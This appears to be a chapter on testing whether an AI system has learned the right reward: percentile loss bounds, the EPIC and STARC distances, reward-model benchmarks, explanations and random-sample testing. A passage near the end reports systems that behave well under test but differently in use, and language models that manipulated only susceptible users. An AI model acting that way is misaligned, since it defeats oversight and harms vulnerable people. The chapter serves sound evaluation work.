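A system that has kept its posterior over reward functions can estimate how far its policy might fall short of the best possible one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw many reward functions from the posterior. For each one, they subtract the policy's value from the value of the best possible policy. They sort these losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, going slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, they take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

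The result depends heavily on the choice of percentile. With 10% slips in its human model, the file-cleaning assistant gives "space" a probability of 0.944 after one deletion by hand. Deleting the next folder would lose nothing for a "space" operator and 5 for a "records" operator, compared with the best action for each. The 90th percentile of the loss is therefore 0 and the 95th is 5. After a second deletion, even the 99th percentile is 0. It would still be 0 if "records" operators valued deletion at −40, because a percentile doesn't depend on the size of rarer losses. The average loss over the worst 1% of cases would rise from 1.8 to about 11 with that change. Brown and Niekum mention this average as an alternative.

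In tests on 200 random grids, the 95th-percentile limit averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The limit was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials. An older method that did not use the posterior gave a limit of 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. Their method correctly ranked a careful policy first and a policy that tried to hit other cars last. A simpler worst-case method ranked the careful policy last because that policy kept to the right-hand lane and the demonstrator had not.

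These limits are reliable only if the model of the human is accurate. When a simulated demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the program assumed near-perfect choices, the limit was often lower than the true loss. The limit can also be too low when the candidates don't include the person's true objective. After the operator under a legal hold has left three folders alone, the assistant gives "records" a probability of 0.963, so the 95th percentile of the loss from archiving is 0, although the operator would actually lose 4.

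### Deciding when to stop collecting demonstrations

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) use the same limit to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and random behaviour, so that users can set a threshold such as 30%. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once the 95th percentile of the divided loss falls below the threshold. By this rule, the file-cleaning assistant would ask for another example after one deletion and stop after two.

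One alternative is to stop collecting demonstrations when the robot's best policy no longer changes. In simulations, this often stopped too early, since several demonstrations in a row may teach the robot the same thing. For example, an operator who archives ten similar folders gives the assistant a stable policy but almost no information about old installers. Another is to hold back some demonstrations and test the robot on them. This was about as accurate as Trinh and colleagues' method but needed more demonstrations.

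Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in two environments. With the new rule, they had to demonstrate actions in 22% and 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% under the alternatives. They also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but those differences could be due to chance. Between 8% and 14% of their demonstrations were not optimal. In separate simulations, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough in fewer than 5% of cases, as long as less than about a fifth of the demonstrations were flawed.

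### Comparing reward functions directly

Good behaviour today doesn't show that a system has learned the right reward function. Suppose a records operator prefers archiving folders to leaving them in place, and leaving them in place to deleting them, but the assistant has learned to rank deleting second. It will archive every folder, as the operator wants, until the archive is full. Then it will start deleting folders that the operator would rather leave in place.

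Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a similar example and propose comparing the reward functions themselves. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't work, because doubling every value changes the numbers without changing the behaviour, and so does moving the reward from emptying the bin to filling it. Their measure, called EPIC, first removes the effect of shifting reward between steps:

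C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn from distributions the tester chooses. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected functions over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric because two functions with different values can be at distance zero, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

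For the file-cleaning assistant's single decision, EPIC compares three values per candidate. The distance between "space" and "records" is 0.94. The earlier assistant that ignored slips inferred values of −2.11 for deleting and 0.92 for archiving, when the true values were −40 and 1. Leaving is 0 in both, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards is only 0.14. Yet that assistant would accept a 30% risk of deleting a folder for a chance to archive it instead of leaving it alone, while the operator would accept only about 2.4%. A small distance therefore doesn't rule out a large error about the outcome that matters most.

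The measured distance also depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze, called Mirage, that matched the true reward everywhere except at a spot behind a wall, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. When they sampled transitions from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017. A learned reward that led to good behaviour was farther away, at 0.036, even though systems trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. When the sample mixed random movement with an expert's routes, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40, which revealed the problem.

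Apart from Mirage, the distances predicted results well. Two learned rewards with distances below 0.07 produced nearly expert behaviour, and two with distances above 0.5 produced poor behaviour, even in a maze with the wall in a different place. The method that learned the two bad rewards also trained a policy alongside each. Those policies did well in the original maze, so watching them would not have revealed that the rewards were bad.

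Wulfe and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the learned rewards are inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue in *STARC* (2023) that EPIC's limit on the loss scales with the overall size of the rewards rather than with the most that a bad choice could lose. For the assistant that underestimated the harm of deletion, the limit is above 100, although no action could lose more than 41.

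STARC measures also remove differences that have no effect in a particular environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to what is at stake. In 49,152 comparisons on small random problems, a STARC measure correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distances were much too high, at about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, but still ranked the alternatives correctly.

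Testers must measure STARC distance in the environment where the system will work, because the distance depends on the environment. Suppose one operator fears losing files and another dislikes deletion itself. The STARC distance between their preferences is zero in an office without backups, where deleting a file means losing it, but not in an office with backups.

### Benchmark scores and trained behaviour

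All these comparisons need a reference reward, which is rarely available for real human preferences. Developers of reward models for language models usually rely on benchmarks made of pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labelled. A model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the better response higher.

A reward model that ranks pairs accurately doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training. In 2023, Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a person, and it ranked 96% of new pairs correctly. Robots trained on it succeeded 40% of the time, while robots trained on the true reward always succeeded. The reward model gave the less successful robots a higher average score. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model's accuracy was 92%, but robots trained on it never succeeded. Irrelevant features, inconsistent labels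 and hidden information all made these failures worse.

More recent evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, though it concerns choosing among answers rather than training. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics test, which used a small language model, the evaluator that had done best on separate data still failed to choose a correct answer for most of the problems where one was available.

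Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model scores deleting an operator's records at −4, archiving them at 1 and leaving them alone at 0, and another gives scores a hundredth as large. Both rank every pair correctly. If a language model originally suggests deletion 20% of the time, then with a penalty weight τ of 1 it will do so 0.3% of the time after fine-tuning on the first reward model and 19% of the time after fine-tuning on the second.

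A reward model can also have high average accuracy and still fail on rare cases. If five of 1,000 pairs involve legal holds, the model can get all five wrong and score 99.5%. Developers can report accuracy on such cases separately. They can also train a system on the reward model and examine the system's behavior before anyone relies on it.

### Asking for an explanation

Someone who can see why a system values an outcome may notice an error that no test case covers. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car that has watched a driver stop for people walking dogs. The car may have learned to stop for people only, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for everything, including leaves, because the demonstrations fit all four rules.

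In their method, the demonstrator chooses a situation, and the system explains its reward there by reporting the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If the demonstrator rejects the explanation, the system shows explanations from other reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the demonstrator picks the one closest to what they meant. The system then updates its estimate and repeats this until the demonstrator accepts every explanation. Unlike the examination by Brown and colleagues, this method can repair an error as well as detect it.

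The file-cleaning assistant might explain that it archives a tax folder because archiving frees space and keeps the files. An operator may notice that the explanation doesn't mention legal holds. Explanations are therefore one of the few tests that can reveal a missing consideration before it causes trouble, but only if the reader spots the gap. Each explanation covers one situation, so somebody also has to think of the right situation to ask about. For a neural network, the contribution listed for each factor is an estimate, and the list may leave out what the network actually relies on.

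### What 300 clean cases show

The simplest test is to compare the system's decisions with the operator's on a random sample of cases. If the true rate of disagreement is d, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a system agrees with the operator in all 300 test cases, testers can say with 95% confidence that it disagrees less than about 1% of the time, because a system with a higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a disagreement. A single disagreement among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

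The calculation requires independent cases drawn from the work the system will do. Three hundred files from three folders may provide little more evidence than three cases. The calculation also doesn't hold if testers keep trying new versions until one passes. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, and each is tested on its own 300 cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

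An assistant can pass a valid test and still fail seriously in use. Suppose one folder in 200 is under a legal hold and the assistant mishandles every one of them. A random sample of 300 folders will include no held folders 22% of the time, and the assistant will then pass. Across 10,000 folders, it would mishandle about 50. Testers who know about legal holds can draw a separate sample of held folders. But if the company faces its first legal hold after the test, the 300 cases provide no information about how the assistant will handle it.

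They also can't show how a system will behave in normal use if it behaves differently during testing. Such a system could pass 300 or 300,000 tests and still disagree with the operator every time in normal use. The language models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained behaved well with most simulated users and manipulated only the susceptible ones, so a tester who seemed hard to manipulate might have seen nothing wrong. Checking a random sample of real decisions afterwards helps if the system can't predict which ones people will check, though by then the system may have deleted something important.

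### Checklist

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Check how well the model predicted the operator's choices | A missing objective or a wrong human model |
| Run the inference on simulated operators | Overconfident inference code |
| Prove properties of the code | A program that departs from its specification |
| Ask a few questions about close calls | Wrong weights on known features |
| Calculate a high percentile of the possible loss | Too little evidence to act on |
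| Measure the distance from a reference reward | Wrong values in situations the sample covers |
| Score the reward model on labelled pairs | Wrong rankings of typical responses |
| Train a system on the reward and examine it | High scores for unwanted behaviour |
| Read explanations of the reward | Reliance on the wrong features, or a missing one |
| Compare decisions on 300 random cases | Disagreement in more than about 1% of similar cases |
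| Check real decisions at random | Behaviour that differs between tests and normal use |
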